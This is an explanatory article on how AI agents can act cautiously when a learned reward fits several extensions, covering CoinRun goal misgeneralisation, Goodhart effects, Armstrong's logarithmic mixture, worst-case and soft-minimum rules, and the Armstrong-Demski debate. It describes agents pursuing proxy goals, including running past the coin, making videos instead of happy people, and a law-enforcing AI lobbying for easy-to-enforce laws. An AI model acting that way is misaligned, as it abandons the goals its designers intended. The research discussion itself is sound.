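# Acting cautiously across several possible extensions of a learned reward

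## Why a learned reward can be extended in several ways

A reward function gives an artificial agent's behaviour a number, higher for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers sometimes write the function by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write down what people want, so researchers let a machine learn the function from human demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. That evidence comes from a limited range of situations. Outside that range, there are usually several ways to extend the learned reward that all fit the evidence but can reward very different actions.

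Some proposals in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) keep several of these extensions and look for actions that are acceptable across them. The proposals differ mainly in how they combine the extensions. Some rules let the agent gamble on the most likely extension, and others can leave it doing almost nothing.

### Rewards, policies and proxies

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A reward function takes a state of the environment, an action and the state that follows, and returns a number. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

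The true reward is the one the designers intend, if they intend a definite one. A proxy is a different reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour as the true reward in most training situations and very different behaviour in some new ones. A candidate reward is any extension of the learned reward that fits the training evidence. The candidates may include the true reward and any number of proxies.

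The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents perform on unseen levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the right end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents showed goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but its goal does not. They still dodged obstacles competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

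The training reward contained no mistakes, but more than one reward function fits it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, reaching the coin (weight w₁) and reaching the right end (weight w₂). In every training level the two happen together and earn 10 points, so we can infer only that w₁ + w₂ = 10. The weights (10, 0) mean "reach the coin", and (0, 10) mean "go right". But (5, 5) also fits, and so does (−5, 15), which penalizes reaching the coin. More levels of the same kind would only repeat the same equation. A level with the coin in the middle, where the character earns 10 points for reaching it without reaching the right end, would add the equation w₁ = 10 and leave (10, 0) as the only solution.

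Real agents have many more than two features to work with, and even "go right" was ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of their trained system separately: the critic, which estimates future reward, and the actor, which chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. So the critic had learned something like "move to the wall", while the actor had learned "move right".

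When the training data fits several extensions of the reward equally well, the learning algorithm's biases determine which one the agent follows. In a maze variant, the same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training favoured colour over shape. If the designer had wanted the agent to reach lines, that choice would have been wrong.

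### What evidence can and cannot rule out

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) write in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. They call this partial identifiability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that the true reward must satisfy. The candidate rewards are those that satisfy every constraint, and together they form the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and then act as if it were the true one.

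Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how quickly different kinds of feedback shrink the set of possible rewards when the reward is a weighted sum of features. A human preference for one course of behaviour over another rules out all weights that would rank them in the opposite order, and the volume of the remaining weights measures the ambiguity. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations shrank this volume most, since each demonstration implies many comparisons. With unlimited queries, direct comparisons shrank it most. But unlimited feedback within a single environment still left some ambiguity, and different environments were needed to reveal the missing constraints. Their teaching algorithm therefore chooses informative environments first and then queries.

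In CoinRun, slightly more varied training levels can fix the problem, at least in principle. Langosco and colleagues found much less misgeneralisation once just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The maze experiments required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the goal, a piece of cheese, at random within one corner region, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

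Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can need more than one revealing level, even though a single one is logically enough to refute "go right". A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly by the true reward. If all values lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Training that gets within ε of the best possible average can therefore settle on this policy whenever α ≤ ε.

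Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable value. In grid-world experiments, this was more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though it did not always work. The method also requires a reliable reward signal on the distinguishing levels. An agent that first meets a distinguishing situation after deployment has no such signal, which is when keeping several candidates could help.

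### Concepts that come apart

Model splintering happens when a change in the world, or in the model of it, splits one concept into several. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain all went together. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police robot with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation repairs this by extending a concept or goal from one setting to a more general one while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

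Sometimes a concept extends to new situations in one obvious way. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong pointed out that a car in a new colour is still plainly a car. "Temperature", however, can be extended in at least two ways, to the physicist's quantity or to the feeling of being hot or cold. A learned reward can likewise have one obvious extension or several, and an agent needs a policy for acting when there are several.

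It could simply pick the likeliest candidate and optimise that. The danger is a Goodhart effect, the loss of true value when an agent optimises a proxy for it hard. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four kinds:

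- **Regressional:** choosing the option with the highest proxy score also selects for the error in that score, so the true value tends to fall short of it.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the world into a region where the proxy and the goal no longer go together as they did in the range people observed.
- **Causal:** the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them.
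- **Adversarial:** another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to claim a bounty on dead ones.

The extremal kind is closest to the problem of extending a reward. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it differs from the regressional kind much as extrapolation differs from interpolation, and they consider it harder to anticipate. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier formal work found that Goodhart's law holds in some cases and fails in others, depending on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the discrepancy between goal and proxy.

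The CoinRun failure does not strictly fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires that optimisation cause the collapse, because the experimenters moved the coin. But a capable agent can bring about unfamiliar situations through its own optimisation, and a collapse caused that way would fit the definition.

### Three separate steps

Handling several candidates involves up to three steps, and a proposal can be good at one and weak at another. The first is to generate the candidates. The second is to apply an aggregation rule, which combines an option's scores under all the candidates into one score. The average and the minimum are the simplest rules, and Armstrong's logarithmic mixture is a less obvious one. The third step, if a human is available, is to ask them which candidate is right.

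In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried all three on the coin problem. Their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, matching "go right" and "reach the coin", without any reward information from the new levels. One agent maximised the average of the two. Another learned which candidate was correct from a human's choice between two images.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
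|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent using the candidate a human chose | 71.70% |

Half of the improvement over the ordinary agent thus came from averaging, before any human answered a question. However, these are a company's own figures for a proprietary algorithm. The agent that used the human's choice also trained further on levels of the new kind, while the ordinary agent did not, so some of its lead may come from the extra training.

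Armstrong and colleagues call the averaging agent "prudent". The label is reasonable in CoinRun, where an agent can often serve both goals in the same level. But the averaging agent can act quite recklessly when the candidate rewards conflict sharply.

### The clutter robot

Suppose a robot has learned a reward for clearing clutter, and it enters a room with some familiar clutter and some objects unlike anything it saw in training. Three candidate rewards fit its evidence. Under A, the unfamiliar objects are clutter. Under B, it does not matter what happens to them. Under C, somebody values them highly. The robot's reward posterior, its probability distribution over the candidates given the evidence, is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.

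The robot has four options: clear everything, clear only the familiar items, sweep the floor without moving any objects, or do nothing. The scores are invented, but the situation is recognisable. Clearing everything is the best option under A and B but disastrous under C. It is best under B because the robot finishes sooner if it does not have to sort the unfamiliar objects from the clutter.

| Option | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) | Average | Minimum |
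|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 10 | 8 | −20 | 6.4 | −20 |
| Clear familiar items only | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Sweep only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average weights each score by the probability of its candidate. For clearing everything, it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6.4, the highest of the four options. A robot that follows the average therefore clears the room and accepts a one-in-ten chance of throwing out something precious. A robot that follows the worst-case rule, also called maximin, chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, which here is sweeping, with a guaranteed 2. Under neither rule does the robot clear only the familiar items, the second option, though a sensible human cleaner would probably do that.

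The minimum does not depend on the probabilities. If C had a probability of one in a million, the worst-case rule would still choose to sweep. This looks absurd if the probabilities are trustworthy, but much less so if nobody knows where they came from. Lazzati and Metelli adopt a worst-case approach because their setting has a set of candidates but no distribution over it.

Both rules depend on how the candidates' scores compare with one another, which the evidence may not determine. Doubling every score under C would leave C's ranking of the options unchanged, but clearing only the familiar items would then have the best average. The worst-case choice also depends on each candidate's zero point, the outcome to which it assigns the score 0. Adding the same constant to every score under C does not change C's top-ranked option or which option has the best average, but it can change which candidate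 gives an option its lowest score, and so change the worst-case choice.

The approach also assumes realisability, meaning that the true reward is among the candidates. If the unfamiliar objects are delicate instruments that dust from a broom would ruin, none of the three columns includes that harm, and a robot that sweeps because it seems safe will ruin them.

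## Armstrong's mixture of rival rewards

Suppose designers train an AI on videos of happy people, hoping it will learn to make people happy. The training data fits the reward they intend, "make humans happy" (R1), but it also fits "make videos of happy humans" (R2). A powerful AI that maximised R2 might fill the universe with videos. Armstrong, who founded the Oxford company Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman, used this example several times in 2022 to explain concept extrapolation.

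Armstrong accepts that R2 fits the training data better, since the AI has seen only videos. But he told AXRP that an AI with a good model of the world should find R1 without much trouble, because it is far easier to connect the videos with real happy people than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

If human feedback cannot show which candidate reward is right, Armstrong suggests having the AI maximise a conservative mixture of the two, such as log(R1) + log(R2). He expects such an AI to produce a great many videos but also to make a great many people happy.

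In this scheme, the AI mixes the rewards and then looks for one policy that scores well on the mixture. It could instead learn a separate policy for each reward and mix the policies. Armstrong is unsure which approach would work best overall. He thinks policies are probably easier to learn than rewards but harder to mix. In CoinRun, for example, if the coin is behind the character, one policy moves left towards the coin and the other moves right towards the wall, so an agent that switched between them at random would dither. An agent with a mixed reward could plan to fetch the coin first and then run right.

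The mixture may also have to be permanent, since Armstrong doubts that a concept like "liberty" has a single correct extension. *Reward splintering for AI design*, an essay on the same approach, suggests first asking why we value the thing in question, or appealing to preferences about our preferences, such as a wish for consistency. But these may also support several extensions, or depend on how the problem is presented. In such cases, the essay proposes allowing several extensions, keeping a conservative mix of them all, and accepting that there is nothing more to learn.

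### Dividing a budget

A small example shows the effect of the logarithms. An AI spends a share x of its budget on people and the rest on videos. Videos are cheap, so the scores are R1 = x and R2 = 1000(1 − x).

If the AI maximises the plain sum, it maximises 1000 − 999x, which is largest at x = 0, so the whole budget goes into videos. If it maximises the logarithmic mixture, it maximises log x + log(1 − x) + log 1000. Its slope is 1/x − 1/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1/2, so people get half the budget. If it maximises the minimum, it raises R1, the lower score, until the two scores are equal. That happens when x = 1000(1 − x), or x = 1000/1001, so people get almost the whole budget.

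The logarithm rewards proportional gains, so doubling R1 from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as doubling R2 from 100 to 200, even though the second gain is a thousand times larger in points. Since the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, the AI never abandons either reward completely. Armstrong compares this with the diminishing returns in human preferences. He says most people have no settled view of how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but few of their possible answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people.

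The table shows the share of the budget that goes to people under each rule, and how that share shifts when we rewrite the scores without changing how each reward ranks outcomes.

| Rule | Original scores | R2 divided by 1000 | 1 added to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | any share (all tie) | 0 |
| Logarithmic mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1000/1001 | 1/2 | 999/1001 |

Dividing R2 by 1000 only subtracts a constant from the logarithmic mixture, so its optimum does not change. This is an advantage over the sum and the minimum, because nobody has a common unit for comparing happy people with videos.

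Adding 1 to R1, by contrast, makes the AI maximise log(1 + x) + log(1 − x). This equals log(1 − x²), which is largest at x = 0, so people get nothing. Adding any constant a between 0 and 1 moves the optimum to (1 − a)/2, so the loss is proportional to a.

The change amounts to choosing a different zero point, and neither zero point is obviously wrong. A score of 0 could mean that the AI has made nobody happy, or that no happy people exist at all. If people already have as much happiness as the whole budget could buy, the second convention adds 1 to R1, and the AI spends everything on videos. Under the minimum, the AI's choice barely changes in this example.

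Armstrong's formula also gives the two rewards equal weight, although he thinks R2 fits the data better. If we weight the logarithms by probability, with p for R1 and 1 − p for R2, the optimum is x = p. An AI that assigned R1 a 1% chance of being right would spend 1% of its budget on people. This is still much more cautious than maximising the average, which would mean spending everything on videos unless p exceeded 1000/1001. But it is a small share if R1 is what the designers meant.

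Even if each candidate has the same weight, a reward that appears in several near-duplicate versions gets extra weight in the total. If the AI generated nine versions of the video reward and one version of R1, it would maximise log x + 9 log(1 − x), and people would get a tenth of the budget. Armstrong expects many candidates in practice, but thinks the simplest will fall into two rough groups, rewards about the video feed and rewards about the people in it. Using one term per group would avoid the problem, provided the AI sorts the candidates correctly.

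### A bargain between two rewards

The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so maximising log(R1) + log(R2) is the same as maximising R1 × R2. John Nash proposed maximising a product of this kind in 1950 as a solution to the bargaining problem. In that problem, two people can share a benefit if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise each gets a fallback called the disagreement point. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over the fallback, (R1 − d₁)(R2 − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the fallback values. Armstrong's formula is the case in which both values are zero.

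This explains why adding 1 to R1 has such a large effect. Suppose one person bargains for R1 and another for R2. If we add 1 to both R1 and d₁, the first person's gains don't change and the budget still splits in half. If we add 1 to R1 alone, that person has more to lose if bargaining breaks down, and so settles for less. Anyone who uses the mixture therefore has to choose a fallback. A natural choice is what would happen if the AI did nothing, though this may be hard to estimate.

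The two proposals can rank options differently when outcomes are uncertain. Nash's bargainers care about expected scores, so they would be as happy with a coin toss between all people and all videos as with an even split. Armstrong puts the logarithms inside the reward, so his AI would average them over the two results of the toss. A result with no happy people scores minus infinity, so the AI would refuse the gamble. That seems right for this case, but if every option carries some risk of a zero, they all score minus infinity and the AI has no basis for choosing between them.

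A mixture also works only if some outcomes are better under both rewards. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, gave the example of a person who wants a high bank balance. Under one extension of this preference, the balance should always be high, while under another it should be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low afterwards. Past that point, any gain under one extension is a loss under the other. In the budget example, by contrast, both rewards are higher under an even split than if the AI spends nothing.

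Armstrong agreed that the method does not really work for strictly opposed values, and called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method". He said that a reward for human flourishing would be easy to combine with one for paperclips, since the AI could produce more of both, but not with one for extreme suffering. His answer to the bank example was that the AI should ignore a sudden reversal unless the person's behaviour gives evidence for it. This keeps arbitrary reversals out of the mixture, but an opposed candidate supported by evidence would still be a problem.

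Aligned AI's later work relied less on the formula. The "prudent" CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues built in 2023 used a plain average. The paper gives no reason, but logarithms would have been awkward there because each candidate scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and almost any policy sometimes fails. Armstrong has also defended averaging more generally. The paper adds that agents should eventually be able to select the correct candidate without the human choosing between images. In the same year, Franklin and colleagues described retraining during deployment as essential to concept extrapolation, but offered no rule for mixing rewards. An undated press release, Aligned AI's *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, calls concept extrapolation the company's core technology, but this marketing claim is not evidence about the mixture.

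### Concepts with yes-or-no answers

The mixture and the minimum are equivalent when the candidates are concepts and an object scores 1 for each concept it fits and 0 for each it does not. The minimum is 1 only if the object fits every candidate, so the objects that pass are the intersection of the candidate concepts. The product of the scores gives the same answer, since a single 0 makes it 0.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a similar idea, the conservative concept, which is simple but has as few instances as possible. He gives the example of a concept whose known instances are 3, 5, 13 and 19. "All odd numbers" is simple. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is also simple, and more conservative. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still, but slightly less simple. The intersection of the three is the set of primes between 3 and 19, which allows 7, 11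 and 17 as new instances.

The rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" also fits the evidence. If we include it among the candidates, the intersection shrinks to the training examples and the AI can never do anything new. Yudkowsky excludes it because it is not simple. An AI that has seen five burritos should be able to make a sixth with a different arrangement of molecules, but should not conclude that a poisoned burrito is fine just because none of the non-burrito examples contained poison. An intersection rule needs a similar limit on which candidates count.

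Yudkowsky also wants the concept to describe the causes of what the AI observes, since a poisoned burrito and a safe one can produce identical images. In the happy-humans case, this would favour R1 over R2 from the start, whereas Armstrong keeps R2 in the mixture and accepts that the AI will make some videos as a result. Yudkowsky does not claim that a narrow concept is enough. An AI told to produce smiles by familiar means might still give people heroin, since the drug already exists. A powerful optimiser might also find a dangerous instance inside even a narrow concept.

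Whether a narrow concept is cautious depends on what the AI uses it for. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. If we decide that they lack "true happiness", the AI no longer has their happiness as a goal and can sacrifice it freely to other goals. A narrow concept is therefore reckless when it determines whose happiness to protect. Taking the minimum over whole rewards can handle this correctly. If each candidate reward gives 1 to actions that harm nobody it counts, an action is permitted only if it harms nobody whom any candidate counts, so protecting more people leaves fewer permitted actions.

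### Splintering as a signal for caution

An AI that always behaved this cautiously would waste much of its time. Some designs have an adjustable level of caution. A quantilizer, for example, samples from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, and somebody has to choose q. Armstrong objects that there is no useful guidance on how cautious to make such designs, or when. He proposes that an AI become cautious when its reward splinters, and very cautious when it splinters a lot. While all the natural extensions of the reward favour the same behaviour, the reward gives the AI no reason to be cautious.

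*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests a way to measure this. The AI gives more weight to candidate rewards that are simple and close to the known reward on the training data. It finds the best score it could achieve under each candidate separately and takes the weighted average of these scores. It then subtracts the best weighted average that a single policy could achieve. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when one policy is best for every candidate.

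In the clutter robot example, the weights are the robot's probabilities. The best scores under A, B and C are 10, 8 and 2, so their weighted average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.6. The best average for a single option is 6.4, from clearing everything, which leaves a gap of 2.2. If the robot could rule out C, clearing everything would be best under both remaining candidates, so the gap would be zero. It could then clear the room without knowing whether the unfamiliar objects were clutter.

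Unlike the logarithmic mixture, the measure depends on the units of the rewards. In the budget example, with equal weights, the separate optima average 500.5 and the best single policy scores 500. The gap is only 0.5, even though that policy spends nothing on people. If we divide R2 by 1000, the gap is still 0.5, but now out of a possible 1. With a threshold chosen for one set of units, the conflict could go undetected in another.

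A new distinction does not always call for caution. The essay describes an AI that talks to people and gets its reward when they click to say they are happy with the interaction. The AI later notices that the people who click also smile. It cannot tell whether the reward depends on the clicks or the smiles, but this makes no practical difference as long as they occur together. The reward splinters when smiling people start to leave without filling in the survey, or bored people click at random. Learning more can sometimes remove the conflict, because if the AI worked out that its programmers had approved of both smiles and clicks for the same underlying reason, it could use that reason to decide cases where only one of them occurs.

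How often the AI becomes cautious depends heavily on which extensions it considers natural. Filan pointed out that the blockchain grows almost every day, and that any concept could in principle change its meaning at the next block. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but said that the set of useful and acceptable extensions does not keep growing in the same way. Identifying that set takes human judgement about what is relevant, which the AI would also have to learn. If it treated every conceivable extension as a candidate, it would never stop being cautious.

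Human values are fragile, in that an outcome can be terrible if it leaves out just one thing people care about. The essay therefore recommends starting with a rule that is too cautious, such as a soft minimum, which is a smooth rule between the average and the minimum. The AI could adopt a more tailored rule as it learned more about what people value. The essay asks for extra caution when the AI's own choices cause the splintering. For instance, an AI trained to enforce the law learns its goal while the law is outside its control. If it later becomes powerful enough to influence legislation, it could improve its score by getting laws passed that are easy to enforce.

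## Whether a minimum avoids Goodhart effects better than an average

An agent that is unsure which candidate reward is right could maximise their average or a hard or soft minimum of them. Armstrong has mostly defended the average. Since 2018 he has argued that averaging avoids Goodhart effects as long as the designers put all their knowledge and uncertainty into the candidates and their probabilities. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied in 2019 that this asks too much of the designers, and that an averaging agent can still sacrifice the true reward.

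### Objects that might matter

In Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), a robot has to cross a grid to a flag and loses 1 point every turn. Its highest-scoring route runs over a baby, so the designers add a 100-point penalty for that. The robot then avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but had left out of the reward. When designers penalize one bad action, an agent often switches to the closest bad action they did not penalize.

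Armstrong would rather have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people care about. It learns from other labelled examples that people value about one object in six, and that the penalty for crushing a valued object is 10 points, a tenth of the penalty for the baby. The expected penalty for crushing an unfamiliar object is therefore 10/6 points, or about 1.67. In Armstrong's grid, the best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, so its expected score is −9 − 10(2/6), about −12.33.

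At these odds, a two-turn detour to spare one object is not worthwhile. If people valued one object in three, the expected harm of crushing one would be 3.33 points, and the detour would be worthwhile. Armstrong's robot crushes only one object at those odds, and at higher odds it takes the longest and safest route. A worst-case robot would treat every object as valuable and take up to nine extra turns to spare each one.

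The averaging robot's caution depends on its estimates, and people tend to underestimate how much they will turn out to care about. Armstrong imagines designers who start with an estimate of one in twelve, raise it to one in nine after some accidents, then to one in six, and stop there, although in hindsight they value one in three. A robot that noticed the pattern in these corrections could go straight to one in three. Armstrong admits that this part of the proposal is undeveloped. He also expects some of the uncertainty to be permanent, which Wei Dai criticised in the comments as a potentially astronomical waste.

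### When an average picks one side

Maximising the average can favour one candidate reward entirely instead of producing a compromise. Later in 2019, Armstrong described a robot on a row of three squares. One candidate reward gives it a point for each turn in the left square, and the other gives it a point for each turn in the right square. If the robot gives the left candidate a weight of 50.1% and the right candidate 49.9%, it goes left and stays there for ever.

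Armstrong denies that this is a mistake. Suppose two people each want one of these rewards maximised, and neither knows which will come out slightly ahead. If the robot commits to the winner, each person can expect half a point per turn. If it shuttles between the two ends, it spends half its time in the middle and each gets only a quarter of a point per turn, so both should prefer the robot that commits.

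A worst-case robot could do better than shuttling by spending the first half of its time on the left and the second half on the right. It would average about 0.5 points per turn instead of 0.501, so its guarantee to both sides would barely lower its average. But if the left candidate had a probability of 90%, the same guarantee would reduce the average from 0.9 to 0.5.

An averaging robot also visits both squares if returns diminish. In Armstrong's version, a turn in a square where the robot has already spent n turns is worth 1/(log n + 1), and later turns count for slightly less. The value of staying put falls towards zero, so the other square eventually becomes more attractive, however unlikely its candidate is. The best policy returns to both squares infinitely often.

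"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. If we ignore the cost of crossing, a robot that is 90% sure of the left candidate would first leave after about 3,000 turns, and one that is 99% sure would first leave after about 10⁴² turns. Returns that diminish this slowly protect a candidate with a decent probability but do little for an unlikely one.

Compromise options can also help. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 points under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right, and another with those values reversed. When the left candidate has a probability of 50.1%, the first square averages 0.60 points, more than the 0.501 on the far left, so the robot settles there. It would return to the far left only if that probability rose above 62.5%. If the extra squares instead give 1.5 points under one candidate and −0.1 under the other, the robot chooses the square worth 1.5 under the left candidate,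 which lowers its score under the right candidate.

How much a small error in the probabilities affects the average depends on the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of policies for which no reward can be increased without reducing another. Suppose a robot divides a budget between two rewards, with a share x going to the first. If the rewards are x and 1 − x, the boundary is a straight line, and giving the first reward a probability of 50.1% is enough for maximizing the average to put the whole budget into it. If the rewards are √x and √(1 − x), the boundary bulges outwards and the same probability gives the first reward 50.2% of the budget, so a small error does almost no harm.

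Armstrong lists further conditions for trusting an average. The true reward must be among the candidates, and the learning process must not give it an unfairly low probability. He thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure, because learning processes usually favour simple rewards and human values are complicated. The candidates also need comparable scales, or the agent will put its effort into whichever plausible reward is easiest to increase.

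### Demski's objections

Demski's reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), argues that if optimising a roughly right proxy is dangerous, it is not obvious why optimising a weighted average of such proxies would be any safer, since the average is also only roughly right. The average might withstand more optimisation than any single proxy, but Demski suspects that it would eventually break down about as badly.

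In an average, the other candidates can also outweigh the true reward. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward has weight w. An option that scores 0 under the true reward and 1 under every other candidate has an average of 1 − w. An option with the opposite scores has an average of w. If w is below 1/2, the agent chooses the first option and achieves nothing of value. A candidate's weight only sets the rate at which the agent trades that candidate's score against the others, so a weight of 40% does not reserve 40% of the resources for that candidate.

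The discussion under the post gives the example of an agent that assigns 50% probability to a reward for paperclips and 50% to a reward for staples. The agent might look for an object that works as both. But if the hybrid takes more than twice as much material as a plain paperclip or staple, the agent will get a higher average reward by making only one of the two.

Demski accepts that real candidates should overlap more than this, because they all fit the same evidence. In familiar situations, some plans will score fairly well under every plausible candidate. But a powerful optimiser will search for something better, and unfamiliar plans far outnumber familiar ones. The candidates also disagree more about unfamiliar plans, so the plan with the highest average may be superb under most candidates and terrible under a few.

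Averaging would be right if the true reward were a random draw from the reward posterior. Demski doubts that anyone could write down such a distribution, because the world is much more complicated than any model an agent inside it can hold. The usual weaker assumption, realisability, is only that the true reward is among the candidates. But people may not have one definite true reward, and if they do, the agent may be unable to represent it.

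Demski would also want calibration, meaning that the agent's estimates are right on average at every score level. If options it scored above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5, a calibrated agent would learn to lower such scores. Updating probabilities on evidence does not guarantee this when the true reward is missing from the candidates. Even a calibrated agent corrects only the errors it meets often, so errors in rare, extreme cases can remain.

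### Steep losses

Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realisability, meaning that the correct reward must be among the candidates. He hoped to ensure this by defining the correct reward as the output of a specified process and making the set of candidates large enough that it must include that reward. But he rejected the threshold of 1/2, which he said applies only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If the true reward falls steeply when something essential is lost, even a small weight on that reward can protect what is essential.

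In the clutter robot example, a robot that averages the candidates' scores still clears everything when candidate C's score for doing so is −20. It switches to clearing only the familiar items once that score falls below −33.

Armstrong added that the best reward function probably "looks like a smoothmin of a subset of the different features", such as happiness or freedom. Under such a reward, plenty of one feature cannot make up for the loss of another. The smoothmin applies to the features within each candidate reward, and the agent still averages across the candidates, whereas the worst-case rule takes the minimum across the candidates.

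He had worked through an example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, and each variable rises with the square root of the spending on it. People care about five known variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. Some variables are "stiff" and need 40 times as much spending for the same result.

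An agent rewarded for the mean of the five known variables puts everything into those five. If the reward is the mean of all 105 variables people care about, the agent puts some resources into the others but leaves the stiff ones barely above zero. If the reward is the lowest of the 105, the agent raises the known variables and the easy unknown ones to the same level. It initially gambles that no stiff variable matters, but with 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, and the agent looks after nearly all of them.

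So an averaging agent can behave very cautiously if value is fragile under the candidates. Demski thought that some further assumption of this kind was necessary, but was unsure about assuming anything about resources. He pointed out that an agent could instead maximise a weighted product of the candidates, which amounts to Armstrong's logarithmic mixture with weights.

### Between the average and the minimum

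A soft minimum applies a similar idea across the candidates. If candidate i has probability pᵢ and gives an option the score Rᵢ, the option's soft minimum is

−(1/β) log Σ pᵢ exp(−βRᵢ).

The exponential gives low scores more weight, and β controls how much more. The result approaches the average as β approaches zero and the minimum as β grows. For the clutter robot, the results are as follows.

| Option | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
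|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | **5.98** | −0.90 | −17.70 | −19.54 |
| Clear familiar items only | 5.08 | **4.92** | **2.27** | 0.46 |
| Sweep only | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is 0.1 or 1, the robot clears only the familiar items, a sensible choice that it made under neither the average nor the minimum. It does the same for any β between about 0.03 and 1.14. This range is wide, but it depends on the units of the scores, so if we doubled every score, we would have to halve β to keep the same behaviour.

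For small β, the soft minimum is approximately the average minus β/2 times the variance of the scores. The variance is 78.2 for clearing everything and only 3.1 for clearing the familiar items, so disagreement between the candidates lowers the soft minimum much more for the first option. *RVPO* (2026) uses this relationship to train language models, replacing the mean of several reward signals with a soft minimum. It first standardises each signal, which reduces the problem of comparing signals in different units.

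The soft minimum also partly answers Demski's point about weights. Every term in the sum is positive, so the sum is at least as large as the true reward's term. An option's true score therefore cannot be lower than its soft minimum by more than (1/β) log(1/p), where p is the probability of the true reward. With p = 0.1, this bound is 2.3 points at β = 1 and 23 points at β = 0.1. The latter is a weak guarantee for a robot whose scores run from −20 to 10.

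A high β has the opposite problem. At β = 1, the −20 in the table enters the sum as exp(20), about 485 million. Even if C had a probability of one in a million, the robot would leave the unfamiliar objects alone.

### Experiments with a soft minimum

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested rules of this kind on small grid worlds where agents had to finish a task quickly and avoid side effects. Each rule transformed the agent's estimate for each objective and added the results. With the transformation 1 − exp(−x), the sum ranks options exactly as an equally weighted soft minimum with β = 1 does. The researchers preferred a version called SFELLA, which uses the same curve for losses but log(x + 1) for gains, so large gains still count.

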